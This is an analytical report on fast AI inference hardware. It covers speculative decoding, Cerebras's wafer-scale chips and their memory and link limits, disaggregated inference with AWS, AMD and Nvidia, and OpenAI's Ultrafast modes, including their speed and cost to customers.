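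4. At the first rejection, the system discards the remaining proposals, draws a replacement from a corrected version of the large model's probabilities, and starts again.

The acceptance rule keeps the output's probabilities the same as the large model's own, so the user gets faster replies without a loss of quality. The gain depends on how often the large model accepts a proposal. Erdil found typical rates of 70 to 90% for Llama models. At 80%, four proposals yield an average of about three tokens per pass through the large model. This would raise the limit of 57 tokens per second on one B200 to nearly 170, before accounting for the time the small model needs.

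Speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle, so it helps less in large batches, where less of that capacity is free. *Speculative Decoding* (2026) tested one version of the method on Llama 3 70B and measured a speed-up of 1.96 times for a single request and 1.72 times for a batch of 32. *AgentSpec* (2026) tested the method with coding agents and measured a speed-up of more than 2.5 times for a single request, but in batches of more than 32 the method was slower than ordinary decoding. The two studies used different tasks and versions of the method, so they do not establish a general batch size at which it stops being useful.

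Newer versions of speculative decoding are faster. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports an average speed almost five times that of ordinary decoding and 30% above the best earlier methods, again with the largest gains in small batches. A comparison between two kinds of chip can therefore change considerably if only one uses speculative decoding. MLCommons included rules for it in its interactive test for DeepSeek-R1, the first MLPerf standard for the method.

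## How a wafer-sized chip works and where it falls short

Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, a technique called wafer-scale integration, to get around the memory-bandwidth limit. A chip that large has room for tens of gigabytes of memory next to its processing units, so the processors do not have to fetch a model's weights from outside the chip.

### From wafer to chip

A chip factory starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimeters across. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a small part of the wafer, then moves along and repeats the process until copies of the pattern cover the surface. One exposure can cover at most 858 square millimeters, about the size of a large postage stamp. The factory builds up the circuit layer by layer, tests every copy, saws the wafer apart along the narrow strips between the copies and discards the ones that failed.

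Some copies always fail, because no factory can keep every speck and flaw off a wafer. In the simplest model, defects fall at random, and a chip works only if none lands on it:

share of working chips = e^(−defects per cm² × chip area in cm²)

If a wafer had 0.1 defects per square centimeter, for example, 90% of 1-square-centimeter chips would work, and 42% of chips of the maximum size would. A chip of 462 square centimeters, the size Cerebras makes, would work about once in 10^20 attempts.

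Texas Instruments and ITT both tried wafer-scale designs in the 1970s and 1980s without releasing a product. The best-funded attempt came from Trilogy Systems, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl started in 1980 with about $230 million from investors. Floods delayed its factory and later ruined the clean room. Defects were also a problem, and Amdahl eventually concluded that the idea needed a yield of 99.99%, which he did not expect for another hundred years.

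Cerebras accepts the defects and designs around them. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) describes the method. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC prints 84 identical blocks on each wafer in a 12-by-7 grid. Cerebras connects neighboring blocks with wires that cross the strips other customers leave empty for the saw. The current chip, the Wafer-Scale Engine 3 (WSE-3), contains 970,000 processing cores, of which Cerebras enables 900,000. Each core is about 0.05 square millimeters, so a defect wastes very little silicon. At the density assumed above, a wafer would have about 46 defects, far fewer than its 70,000 spare cores.

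The wiring still has to bypass the bad cores, so Cerebras orders custom masks (the stencils used in lithography) for the upper wiring layers of each batch of wafers. The masks add considerably to the cost, but nearly every wafer ends up in a working machine.

### Power and heat

The wafer needs 25 kilowatts at about 1 volt, so it draws around 25,000 amperes. Cerebras cannot feed that much current in from the wafer's edges, so 84 converters on the far side of the circuit board, one behind each block, deliver it straight through the board.

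All of that power becomes heat, an average of about 50 watts per square centimeter. Air cooling failed because the type of heat spreader used in large GPU servers dries out when made as wide as a wafer. Cerebras instead presses a water-cooled copper plate against the silicon. The silicon and the circuit board expand at different rates as they warm up, enough to crack an ordinary package of this size. To prevent this, Cerebras lets the plate slide against the wafer and joins the wafer to the board with a flexible connector.

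Cerebras sells the wafer, power supplies, pumps and network hardware together as the CS-3. It needs about three times as much coolant per kilowatt as Nvidia's reference design, and the water must be cooler, at about 21°C. Nvidia's racks accept water of up to 45°C, which outside air can often provide without a chiller. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for a CS-3 and an attached server for storing KV caches cost $450,000. TSMC charges only about $20,000 for the bare wafer, and custom masks, power converters and cooling account for much of the rest.

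### The WSE-3 beside Nvidia's chips

The table compares the WSE-3 with Nvidia's B200. The areas, the transistor counts and the wafer's memory figures come from Cerebras's prospectus, and the link speeds come from Xie and colleagues.

| | WSE-3 | B200 | WSE-3 ÷ B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | 46,225 mm² | about 1,600 mm² | 29 |
| Transistors | 4 trillion | 208 billion | 19 |
| Memory | 44 GB of SRAM | 192 GB of HBM | 0.23 |
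| Memory bandwidth | 21,000 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2,625 |
| Link to other chips | 0.15 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 0.17 |

The wafer has far more memory bandwidth than a single B200 package, but less memory and a slower connection to neighboring chips. Both the high bandwidth and the small capacity come from SRAM, the fast memory that Cerebras builds into the processor.

Newer Nvidia chips widen the gap in memory capacity. The B300 and the later Rubin GPU each have 288 GB, according to 虎嗅网's *Cerebras的故事* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. Nvidia has described a rack with 144 Rubin GPUs and 144 companion chips for long prompts. The rack has 1.7 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth, about a twelfth of one WSE-3's, and 100 terabytes of memory, more than 2,000 times the WSE-3's.

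Arithmetic speed is harder to compare. Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops (125 million billion operations per second) for the WSE-3. Xie and colleagues point out that the chip reaches this speed only if it can skip seven of every eight operations because they involve zeros. Without skipping, the figure is 15.6 petaflops at 16-bit precision. A single B300 GPU reaches 13.5 petaflops and a Rubin GPU 35, but both at 4-bit precision, which is easier. Even allowing for the difference in precision, the wafer does little arithmetic for its size.

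### Why 2,625 times the bandwidth gives at most 15 times the speed

The companies' claim of a 15-fold gain is based on gpt-oss-120b, which uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* reports that Cerebras later advertised more than 4,400 tokens per second for this model on a newer system and called that up to 30 times the speed of GPUs. Those figures imply that the GPUs produce about 150 tokens per second, so a system 15 times as fast would produce about 2,200.

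The hardware's theoretical limits are far higher. This table gives them for one user, assuming 16-bit weights spread over six wafers. A signal takes about 5 microseconds to pass from one CS-3 wafer to the next, according to 凤凰网's *30倍速度碾压英伟达GPU！Cerebras发布CS-4加速器* (2026), a Chinese news report.

| What limits the speed | Calculation | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 21 PB/s ÷ 10.2 GB | about 2,060,000 |
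| Arithmetic | 15.6 petaflops ÷ 10.2 billion operations | about 1,530,000 |
| Passing data between wafers | 1 ÷ (6 × 5 microseconds) | about 33,000 |
| Speed implied by Cerebras's claims | | about 2,200 |

At 2,200 tokens per second, each token takes about 455 microseconds. Reading the weights at full bandwidth would take half a microsecond of that, so faster memory would hardly help. Unlike on a GPU, arithmetic would become the limit slightly before memory does, because the WSE-3 can perform only 0.74 operations for each byte it reads, while decoding for one user needs about one.

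Real systems also cannot use the full 21 petabytes per second for one user. That figure is the combined bandwidth of 900,000 cores, each reading its own memory of about 49 kilobytes. A model's layers run in order, so cores that hold other layers or unselected experts have to wait. Cerebras could spread every layer over the whole wafer to keep more cores busy, but results would then have to travel farther. Much of the remaining time probably goes to moving results between cores and waiting for the slowest core, and some of it to other users' requests.

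The GPU rate of 150 tokens per second is well below the roughly 780 that one B200's bandwidth would allow for this model. Commercial services usually run GPUs with large batches to save money, so the factor of 15 partly reflects that choice. GPU operators can also divide each layer among several chips, which Cerebras cannot do across wafers because the links between them are slow.

### What fits in 44 gigabytes

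At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, one wafer can hold a model of at most 22 billion parameters:

44 GB ÷ 2 bytes = 22 billion

Larger models need more wafers. For a model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each:

1,000 GB ÷ 44 GB per wafer = 22.7, so at least 23 wafers

Four B300s could hold the same weights. Storing each weight in 4 bits would reduce the number of wafers to 12 but lose some accuracy.

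A large model's weights leave little room on the wafers for the KV cache. Cerebras ran Llama 3 70B on four wafers, which hold 176 GB in total. The weights take up 140 GB at 16 bits, leaving 36 GB for the cache. That is enough for 13 conversations of 8,000 tokens, while a single B200 has room for 19 after loading the same weights. One conversation of 128,000 tokens needs 42 GB and would not fit on the four wafers.

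Long conversations are common in the work where speed is most attractive, such as coding. Xie and colleagues recorded about 432,000 requests from coding agents and found a median length of around 96,000 tokens. Cerebras designs its service for an average of 64,000, and in May 2026 its public service accepted at most 128,000. The KV-cache server attached to each CS-3 has 6 terabytes of ordinary memory, but data can move on or off the wafer at only 150 GB per second. Fetching a 42 GB cache through one wafer's connection would take more than a quarter of a second.

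Newer models need much smaller caches, which makes the problem less severe. DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, compresses its cache heavily. Xie and colleagues calculate that it would need 24 CS-3 systems, which would cost as much as five of Nvidia's GB300 racks. The wafers would have about 1 terabyte of memory in total, and the racks about 100 terabytes. The racks could therefore serve many more people at once, though each would wait longer.

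### Running one model on several wafers

Cerebras splits a large model across wafers by layer. For Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, each of the four wafers could hold 20. The first wafer runs its layers and sends the result to the second, and so on until the last one produces a token, which goes back to the first wafer to start the next step. This method, called pipeline parallelism, suits slow links because the wafers exchange only the intermediate results for each token, which are tiny compared with the weights.

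If 23 wafers served a single user, only one would work at a time and the other 22 would be idle. To keep them all busy, Cerebras has to process at least 23 groups of requests at once, each at a different point in the model, and every group needs memory for its own caches. Xie and colleagues argue that this defeats the purpose of the wafer, which works best with few users.

Each extra wafer also adds a delay of about 5 microseconds per token. With 23 wafers, the delay totals 115 microseconds, which alone limits each user to about 8,700 tokens per second. That is still much faster than any service Cerebras offers, so for very large models the memory shortage is a more serious problem than the delay between wafers.

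In May 2026, the largest model in regular production on Cerebras's public service was gpt-oss-120b, which Xie and colleagues took as a sign that bigger models were hard to serve economically. But Cerebras (2026) reported in its second-quarter results that by August it was running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time, at 750 tokens per second. The capacity limit increases the number of machines large models need, and probably the price, but evidently does not rule them out.

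### Why Cerebras cannot easily add memory or faster links

An SRAM cell normally uses six transistors to store one bit. At that rate, the wafer's 44 GB of SRAM requires about 2.1 trillion transistors, about half of its total. A GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs only one transistor and one capacitor per bit, and manufacturers can stack it in layers beside the processor.

For decades, chipmakers fitted more SRAM into the same area by shrinking the transistors, but this has almost stopped working. Cerebras's first chip had 18 GB of SRAM and its second had 40 GB. Its third, the WSE-3, is made with a still finer process and has about half again as many transistors as the second, but only 10% more SRAM. Xie and colleagues report that SRAM cells are no smaller in TSMC's most common 3-nanometer process than in the 5-nanometer process used for the WSE-3, and they expect little shrinkage from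 later processes. Since the chip already fills the wafer, Cerebras would have to give up cores to add SRAM.

The links are slow because of the way TSMC prints the wafer. All 84 blocks have to be identical so that their wires meet at the borders. To add more network circuits at the edge, Cerebras would have to put them in every block, including those in the middle, where they could not reach the outside. There, the circuits would waste silicon and force the wiring between cores to take detours.

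Cerebras is developing an optical layer, bonded to the wafer, that would send data out through the top instead of the edges. The company says that the layer is for scientific computing and that language models do not need the extra bandwidth. The claim about language models is plausible for the small amounts of data in a pipeline, but less so for moving large KV caches.

### Disaggregated inference

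Cerebras can also get more from each wafer by giving it less to do. Running prefill and decode on separate machines, known as disaggregated inference, lets GPUs take over prefill, which does not need the wafer's memory bandwidth. With GPUs and Cerebras systems, a request goes through these steps:

1. Routing software receives the prompt and chooses a GPU server, preferably one that still has the cache from earlier in the conversation.
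2. The GPUs process the whole prompt and build the KV cache for every layer.
3. Transfer software copies the cache over the network, directly from the memory of one machine to that of the other.
4. Each wafer receives the part of the cache that belongs to its layers.
5. The Cerebras systems generate the reply token by token and return it to the user.

Separating the two jobs also makes replies arrive more steadily. When one machine does both, a long new prompt can delay every reply already in progress. *Disaggregated Inference [BETA]*, a technical guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lists avoiding these delays among the main benefits of the separation.

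Copying the cache takes time, but only once per request. For a 10,000-token prompt, Llama 3 70B produces a 3.3 GB cache. Four wafers, each receiving a quarter of it at 150 GB per second, could load it in about 5.5 milliseconds. A 100,000-token prompt would take about 55 milliseconds, well below the usual targets for the time to first token. These times are best cases, because many requests share the network. *Next-Level Inference*, a guide from the developers of the widely used inference program vLLM, warns that the transfer can become a new bottleneck.

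The split may not be worthwhile for short prompts. Modular, an AI software company, found that performance could fall by 20 to 30% when the workload was too small or the operator had not tuned the system for it. The split suits coding agents much better because their prompts are long.

### The designs with AWS, AMD and Nvidia

Cerebras announced three versions of this system in 2026. All use the CS-3 for decode and differ mainly in the chips that run prefill.

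The AWS version, announced in March, uses Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. In *The GPU Is Being Split in Half* (2026), Cerebras expected five times the throughput of an "aggregated" system, which runs both stages on the same machines. StorageNewsletter's *Nvidia GTC 2026* (2026) describes the gain as five times more high-speed token capacity in the same hardware footprint. The companies announced that the service would reach Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models, "in the next couple of months" (Cerebras, 2026). In August, Cerebras postponed disaggregated inference on Bedrock to the first quarter of 2027.

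AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, joined in July. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Cerebras would install AMD's Helios racks in its own data centers for prefill, and again gave the gain as fivefold. The only measurement so far is of this version. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) compared tokens per megawatt on Cerebras's public service before and after the company switched on the AMD GPUs. On the afternoon of November 14, throughput per megawatt for gpt-oss-120b rose fivefold with no loss of speed for individual users.

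The baseline in that test was a group of CS-3s doing all the work alone, so the result does not mean that the combined system produces five times as many tokens per megawatt as GPUs. It also indicates how poorly the wafers suited prefill. Suppose that CS-3s previously spent a share *f* of their time on prefill, and that after the change they use a share *w* of the total power, with the GPUs using the rest. If the whole gain came from the time saved, then:

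gain = *w* ÷ (1 − *f*)

If the GPUs use a fifth of the power, a fivefold gain requires the wafers to have spent 84% of their time reading prompts before the change (*f* = 84%). The gain would be smaller for customers with short prompts and long replies. The fivefold figure also comes from one model on one afternoon, and Cerebras published only the ratio, not the number of tokens.

Separating the stages on GPUs alone brings a smaller improvement. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut* reports that the separation helped Nvidia's GB200 racks deliver nearly 50% more performance per GPU than a smaller server that ran both stages together on GPUs of the same generation. Some of that gain may have come from the rack's design, which links 72 GPUs instead of eight.

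The Nvidia version followed on December 1. GB300 NVL72 racks, each with 72 GPUs, run prefill, and Nvidia's open-source program Dynamo divides the work between them and the CS-3s. According to Faisal's *Nvidia and Cerebras Team Up to Split AI Inference in Two* (2026), a Cerebras program called KVPortal runs on the Nvidia side and sends the cache over Ethernet. Operators can switch GPUs between prefill and other work as demand changes. Nvidia promises greater throughput per megawatt, but Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) noted that the companies had given no benchmarks, power figures or customer names.

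| Partner | Prefill hardware | Claimed gain over CS-3 alone | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Trainium | 5 times, expected | Due on Bedrock in early 2027 |
| AMD | Instinct GPUs | 5 times per megawatt, measured on one model | In production on Cerebras's service |
| Nvidia | GB300 NVL72 | No figure | Due on Cerebras's service in 2026; first customer installations under way |

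Cerebras plans to use disaggregated inference across hundreds of megawatts in its own and partners' data centers by the end of 2027. If the fivefold gain holds for OpenAI's models, each megawatt in the agreement could serve far more users at the same speed, though some of those megawatts would power another company's chips.

### CS-4 and the systems after it

Cerebras introduced the CS-4, a rack with three WSE-3 Turbo wafers, in August 2026. The wafers use the same 5-nanometer design but run at a higher clock speed and draw more power. Each still has 44 GB of SRAM, as Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference* reports. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, expect twice the speed per user at about the same cost per wafer.

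The three wafers have a combined memory bandwidth of 129.6 petabytes per second, or 43.2 each. This explains why Cerebras advertises the wafer as having 2,625 times the bandwidth of a B200 in one place and 5,400 times that of a GB300 GPU in another, even though the two Nvidia chips have the same bandwidth. The correct ratio for the Turbo wafer is 5,400.

The improved links may help large models more. 凤凰网 reports 7.2 terabits per second for the rack, which works out to 300 GB per second for each wafer, double the CS-3's rate. The delay between wafers falls from about 5 microseconds to 2. A trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter would still need 23 wafers, so a single copy would occupy eight racks and, at 125 to 135 kilowatts per rack, draw about a megawatt.

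In *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, Cerebras also claims that a "CS-4 solution" delivers up to ten times more throughput per watt than the CS-3. A higher clock speed cannot explain this, since it raises power along with performance. The figure probably includes the benefit of disaggregation, because the "solution" could include the AMD GPUs that Cerebras offered for prefill alongside the new system.

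The CS-5 is on the 2027 roadmap that Cerebras and Nvidia published in December, but they gave no specifications for it. The two companies are also exploring NVLink Fusion, which would let other firms' chips use Nvidia's fast connections.

A real increase in memory is further off. At the Hot Chips conference in August, Cerebras said it would stack a layer of DRAM, the denser kind of memory used in HBM, on top of the wafer in the CS-6, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Factories already bond wafers together, but they normally cut them into chips afterwards. Xie and colleagues doubt that bonding two wafers and keeping them whole will be quick or easy, because heat and mechanical stress could damage such a large stack. OpenAI's capacity is due by the end of 2028, so most of it will probably use wafers without the extra layer.

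## Is speed worth buying? OpenAI's reasons and the measurements

OpenAI agreed to pay for Cerebras's wafers, which hold little memory, because they generate text quickly. The purchase makes sense only if faster answers make people use AI more or for more valuable work, Cerebras's machines are faster than the alternatives on the models OpenAI serves, and the gain exceeds the extra cost of producing each token quickly.

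In its January post, OpenAI justified buying speed mainly by its effect on users. It listed answering hard questions, generating code, creating images and running AI agents as tasks in which people wait for a model. Feldman, quoted in the same post, compared real-time inference to broadband, which "transformed the internet". The comparison implies that speed would create new uses as well as shorten waits in existing ones.

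OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026), which announced the company's first model on Cerebras's machines four weeks after the agreement, says that GPUs "deliver the most cost effective tokens for broad usage". The Cerebras purchase therefore has to pay for itself in the part of OpenAI's business where customers care about response speed.

### The models OpenAI has run on Cerebras

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on February 12, 2026, for use in Codex, its coding agent. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras chips* called the release OpenAI's first production deployment on non-Nvidia hardware. The model generates more than 1,000 tokens per second. It is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, so the speed comes partly from its size and partly from the hardware. OpenAI did not say how much each contributes.

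Codex-Spark also differs from the larger model in that, by default, it makes small, targeted edits and runs tests only when the user asks. That saves time but leaves more checking to the programmer. OpenAI reported strong results on two coding benchmarks in a fraction of the larger model's time, but described Codex-Spark as a capable small model, not an equal of its best models. At launch it handled only text, up to 128,000 tokens at once.

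OpenAI offered Codex-Spark as a research preview to subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, an expensive plan for heavy users. It also gave a few companies access through its API, which lets developers send requests from their own programs. OpenAI did not charge subscribers separately for Codex-Spark, but it set separate usage limits and warned that people might have to queue when demand was high.

At 1,000 tokens per second, a 500-token edit takes half a second to generate, and delays that nobody noticed before become a large part of the wait. OpenAI therefore rewrote some of the software around the model. It cut the overhead of each exchange between the user's computer and its servers by 80%, the overhead per token by 30%, and the time to first token by half. It planned to extend these improvements to its other models, so people using models that run on GPUs would benefit too.

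GPT-5.6 Sol followed on August 13 and is a more important test because it was OpenAI's most capable model at the time. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that it runs on Cerebras at up to 750 tokens per second, or up to 14 times the speed of Standard, the ordinary service. Those figures imply that Standard produces about 54 tokens per second.

Cerebras (2026) wrote that the Ultrafast version uses the same weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings as the ordinary one. If so, customers get the extra speed without the loss of quality that came with Codex-Spark.

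However, OpenAI limited the preview to a small group of selected customers, published no price with the announcement, and promised to expand access as capacity grew. On its sign-up page, *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*, the company said it would choose applicants based on their workload and the available capacity.

### Whether faster answers change what people do

An adult reads about four words a second and standard GPT-5.6 Sol writes roughly 40, so someone who reads a chat answer from top to bottom gains little from faster output once the text starts to appear. Speed matters more for tokens that nobody reads in order, such as hidden reasoning steps, long files of code, and the messages an agent exchanges with other software. It also matters in a spoken conversation, where a pause of a few seconds is awkward.

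Most of the uses OpenAI lists for Ultrafast fit this pattern. They include diagnosing a system failure while the system is still down, checking a financial transaction before it goes through, and answering a shopper who might otherwise leave. In these cases a late answer can lose most of its value. OpenAI's engineers use the mode to read logs and test explanations during outages. Its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning. With Ultrafast, they expect to fit several rounds into one working day.

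Customers and staff also say the speed changes how they work. John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street said it lets developers work alongside the model with more focus. Jeffrey Wang, a researcher at OpenAI, said in Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) that tasks now finish before he has time to switch to something else. This benefit is plausible, because a programmer who waits two minutes for an agent often starts another job and then has to remember where the first one stood. But OpenAI and Cerebras chose which comments to publish, and neither man gave a measurement.

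Purchases are better evidence than praise that customers want speed. In its second-quarter results, Cerebras reported new capacity agreements with Cognition and Lovable, which sell AI coding tools. It also reported a partnership with the security company CrowdStrike, which uses fast models to inspect business traffic as it passes through a network. A slow model would delay the traffic, so this product probably could not exist without fast ones. Cerebras's revenue from cloud and other services rose 281% from a year earlier, to $126 million, but that total includes whatever OpenAI paid, so it is not independent evidence that OpenAI's customers want speed.

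These purchases indicate that some businesses value fast answers. OpenAI makes the broader claim that people do more with the product and stay longer when it responds in real time. Comparing fast-mode customers with everyone else would not show whether this is true, because people who already use the product heavily are more likely to pay for a fast mode.

OpenAI was unusually well placed to find out whether speed was worth buying, because it had the same model running at two speeds. It could have randomly assigned users to each speed and counted how many tasks they gave the model over the following months. In its August announcement, eight months after signing the contract, OpenAI gave no usage figures. It wrote that it was working with early customers to learn where the speed "makes the biggest difference".

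### How much sooner the work is finished

A model that generates tokens 14 times faster does not finish a job 14 times sooner. OpenAI estimates the duration of a coding task by adding four parts:

task time = output tokens ÷ generation speed + prompt tokens ÷ prefill speed + time spent running tools + network delays

Faster decode reduces only the first part. If generation takes up a share *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole task speeds up by:

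overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the same Gene Amdahl who tried to build wafer-scale chips in the 1980s.

Cerebras measured the effect on July 31 with GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional tasks such as legal briefs, financial models and engineering reports. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at both speeds with the same reasoning setting, and the Ultrafast version finished 5.6 times faster with no loss of quality. This is the most useful published test of the hardware because both runs used the same model. However, Cerebras ran the test itself and described the tasks only as a sample matched for quality.

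A 14-fold gain in generation speed and a 5.6-fold gain overall imply that generation took up about 88% of the original time. We can use that share to estimate how long an hour of such work would take at other generation speeds.

| Generation speed, compared with Standard | Time for a task that takes 60 minutes on Standard |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 28 minutes |
| 8 times | 14 minutes |
| 14 times | 11 minutes |
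| Unlimited | 7 minutes |

The estimates assume that generation ran at 14 times the baseline speed throughout and that nothing else became faster. Real gains were probably less regular, but the first increases in speed would still save most of the time under other assumptions. Going from 8 to 14 times the baseline saves another three minutes, and at 14 times, most of the task time is already spent waiting for tools, prompts and the network.

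Cerebras also reports that Ultrafast finished questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, 6.9 times faster, but it is unclear than what. The text around the figure compares Ultrafast with the standard version of the same model, but two weeks earlier Cerebras had published almost the same ratio for a test against Claude Fable 5, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

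In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast answered all 2,500 questions in 11 hours and 11 minutes, an average of 16 seconds each. Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, or 113 seconds each, with comparable accuracy. Cerebras tested the two models on different days and used a different agent program for each. The models may also have generated very different numbers of tokens per question. The result is useful to a customer choosing between the two services, but it does not show how much of the difference in speed came from the chip.

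### What Cerebras is faster than

The January claim of "up to 15 times", based on gpt-oss-120b, is hard to check by repeating the test. The accompanying note did not specify which GPUs the companies meant, how many users shared them or when the speed was measured.

OpenAI's August figure of 14 times suits this purpose better because it applies to a leading model with identical weights. Its baseline is still Standard, a service that OpenAI has reason to run cheaply with many users in each batch. Since July 30, OpenAI has also offered GPT-5.6 Sol in a Fast mode. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) puts Fast mode's speed at up to 2.5 times Standard, which would be about 134 tokens per second. At that speed, Fast mode would still be five to six times slower than Cerebras's machines.

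All these figures are maximums. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* guarantees large business customers only 80 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, 60% of the implied top speed. The guarantee applies to the median request in each five-minute period. OpenAI gave no guaranteed minimum when it announced Ultrafast, so the difference between the modes may be smaller or larger in actual use.

Cerebras calculated that Ultrafast was 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5 times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode. For the Anthropic models, it used speeds published by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. If Ultrafast runs at 750 tokens per second, those ratios imply about 68 tokens per second for Fable 5 and 150 for Opus 4.8. Cerebras compared its own top speed with speeds that someone else had measured, which favors its product, but that difference alone can't explain a fivefold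 lead. In August, no other service in these comparisons came close to Cerebras's speed on a model of this quality.

However, the lead was over the GPU services that companies chose to sell, not the fastest service that GPUs could provide. Operators can make GPU services faster with small batches, speculative decoding and custom software if customers will pay for it. OpenAI appears to have done this two months later.

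### GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast and the choice of Nvidia

OpenAI announced GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29. In the GPT-5.6 generation, "Sol" was the name of the strongest model, but in the GPT-6 generation Sol ranked below Astra (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*). GPT-6.1 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on one software engineering benchmark and fell just short of it on a test of multistep office work. Its standard price is a fifth of Astra's, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*.

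AI Watch's *OpenAI、Astra並み性能を5分の1の価格で実現した「GPT-6.1 Sol」をリリース* (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI was also launching Ultrafast versions of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Customers could use the Sol version by October 9, according to IT之家's *OpenAI推出GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast版* (2026). It runs up to 8 times as fast as standard GPT-6.1 Sol and costs 6 times as much.

The Ultrafast name had been associated with Cerebras since August, but this version runs on Nvidia's GPUs. 杨, in *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”*, attributes the information to CNBC. Days before the announcement, the Chinese financial site that published 杨's article had reported that OpenAI was planning a $500 subscription with its fastest services, possibly using Cerebras's machines. Investors who expected more business for Cerebras were disappointed, and its shares fell 20% in a week.

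| Model and mode | Hardware | Top speed | Price per million tokens, input / output | Access at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Cerebras | more than 1,000 tokens per second | no separate price for subscribers | ChatGPT Pro preview; a few API partners |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | Cerebras | 750 tokens per second, 14 times Standard | not in the announcement | selected API customers |
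| GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast | Nvidia GPUs | 8 times Standard | $12 / $60 | API; the "Pro 500" plan; eligible business and education plans |

The two Ultrafast speeds are not directly comparable, because OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Sol's only as a multiple of its standard speed. If the standard version also generates 54 tokens per second, the fast version generates about 430. For the fast version to match Cerebras's 750, the standard version would have to generate 94. Several hundred tokens per second is realistic for GPUs, since SemiAnalysis recorded 494 for GLM-5.

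So Cerebras was probably still faster, but less than twice as fast instead of fourteen times as fast. The table of task times suggests that, on work like the GDP-Val tasks, the GPU version would save 46 minutes of each hour and the Cerebras version would save 49.

OpenAI did not publish its reasons for using GPUs. The most likely reason is a shortage of Cerebras machines. In August, OpenAI was still admitting selected customers one group at a time. In October, it offered GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast in every region it supports, and customers could keep their data within the United States or the European Union. A launch that wide needed many machines in several places, which OpenAI already had from its other suppliers.

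Engineers may also have had little time to prepare the models for Cerebras's wafers. They have to divide each new model among the wafers and adapt its software, while OpenAI develops and serves its models on GPUs from the beginning. Cerebras was testing GPT-5.6 Sol by July 10, five weeks before the preview, and GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast was available ten days after OpenAI announced the model.

A third possible explanation is memory. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol for agents that reuse the same context across many requests, and it charges 95% less for input that the system has already processed. To offer that discount, an operator has to keep many users' KV caches ready, and Cerebras's wafers have little room for them. The GPU software also improved. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten some of the small programs that run its models, which helped cut serving costs by 20%, and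 had run experiments that raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%. Such gains make a fast GPU service cheaper to run, though they are too small to produce an eightfold increase in speed.

Altman answered the speculation on X that Friday. He called Cerebras a close partner and wrote that they were working together deeply on the frontier of speed. In the part 杨 quotes, he did not dispute the choice of GPUs or promise that a particular model would move to Cerebras. The post suggests that OpenAI wanted the relationship to continue, which its contract already made likely.

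Analysts at the bank Citi expected AI laboratories to launch their newest models on internal chips, then move them to outside providers or Cerebras's cloud. "Internal" presumably means machines that a laboratory already uses, since the GPUs in this case came from Nvidia. On that view, the launch of GPT-6.1 Sol was little guide to Cerebras's future, and Citi left its forecasts of Cerebras's revenue through 2028 unchanged.

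GPT-5.6 Sol fits Citi's account, because OpenAI's standard service ran it before the Ultrafast preview on Cerebras. The delay matters because by the end of September, less than seven weeks after that preview, OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as its best model and was selling GPT-6.1 Sol for a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's output price. If each model reaches Cerebras a month or two after its release, customers have to choose between the newest model and the fastest hardware. Many would choose the newest model, especially if GPUs can already run it eight times faster than usual.

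### What customers pay for speed

OpenAI charges more for its fast modes, so we can estimate how much a customer must value time for them to be worthwhile. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 could run 1.5 times faster in Codex for 2.5 times the price, according to Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Ships GPT-5.5 as Agentic AI Race Turns Into a Weekly Sprint*. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol could run 2.5 times faster for twice the price. This improvement came before OpenAI offered a leading model on Cerebras.

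The price of an hour of waiting saved is:

cost per hour saved = extra price per token × standard tokens per hour ÷ (1 − 1/*s*)

Here *s* is the speed relative to the standard mode. The table uses an assumed standard rate of 54 tokens per second, or about 193,000 per hour, for all three models and counts only output tokens. For GPT-5.5, it combines the speed in Codex with the API price.

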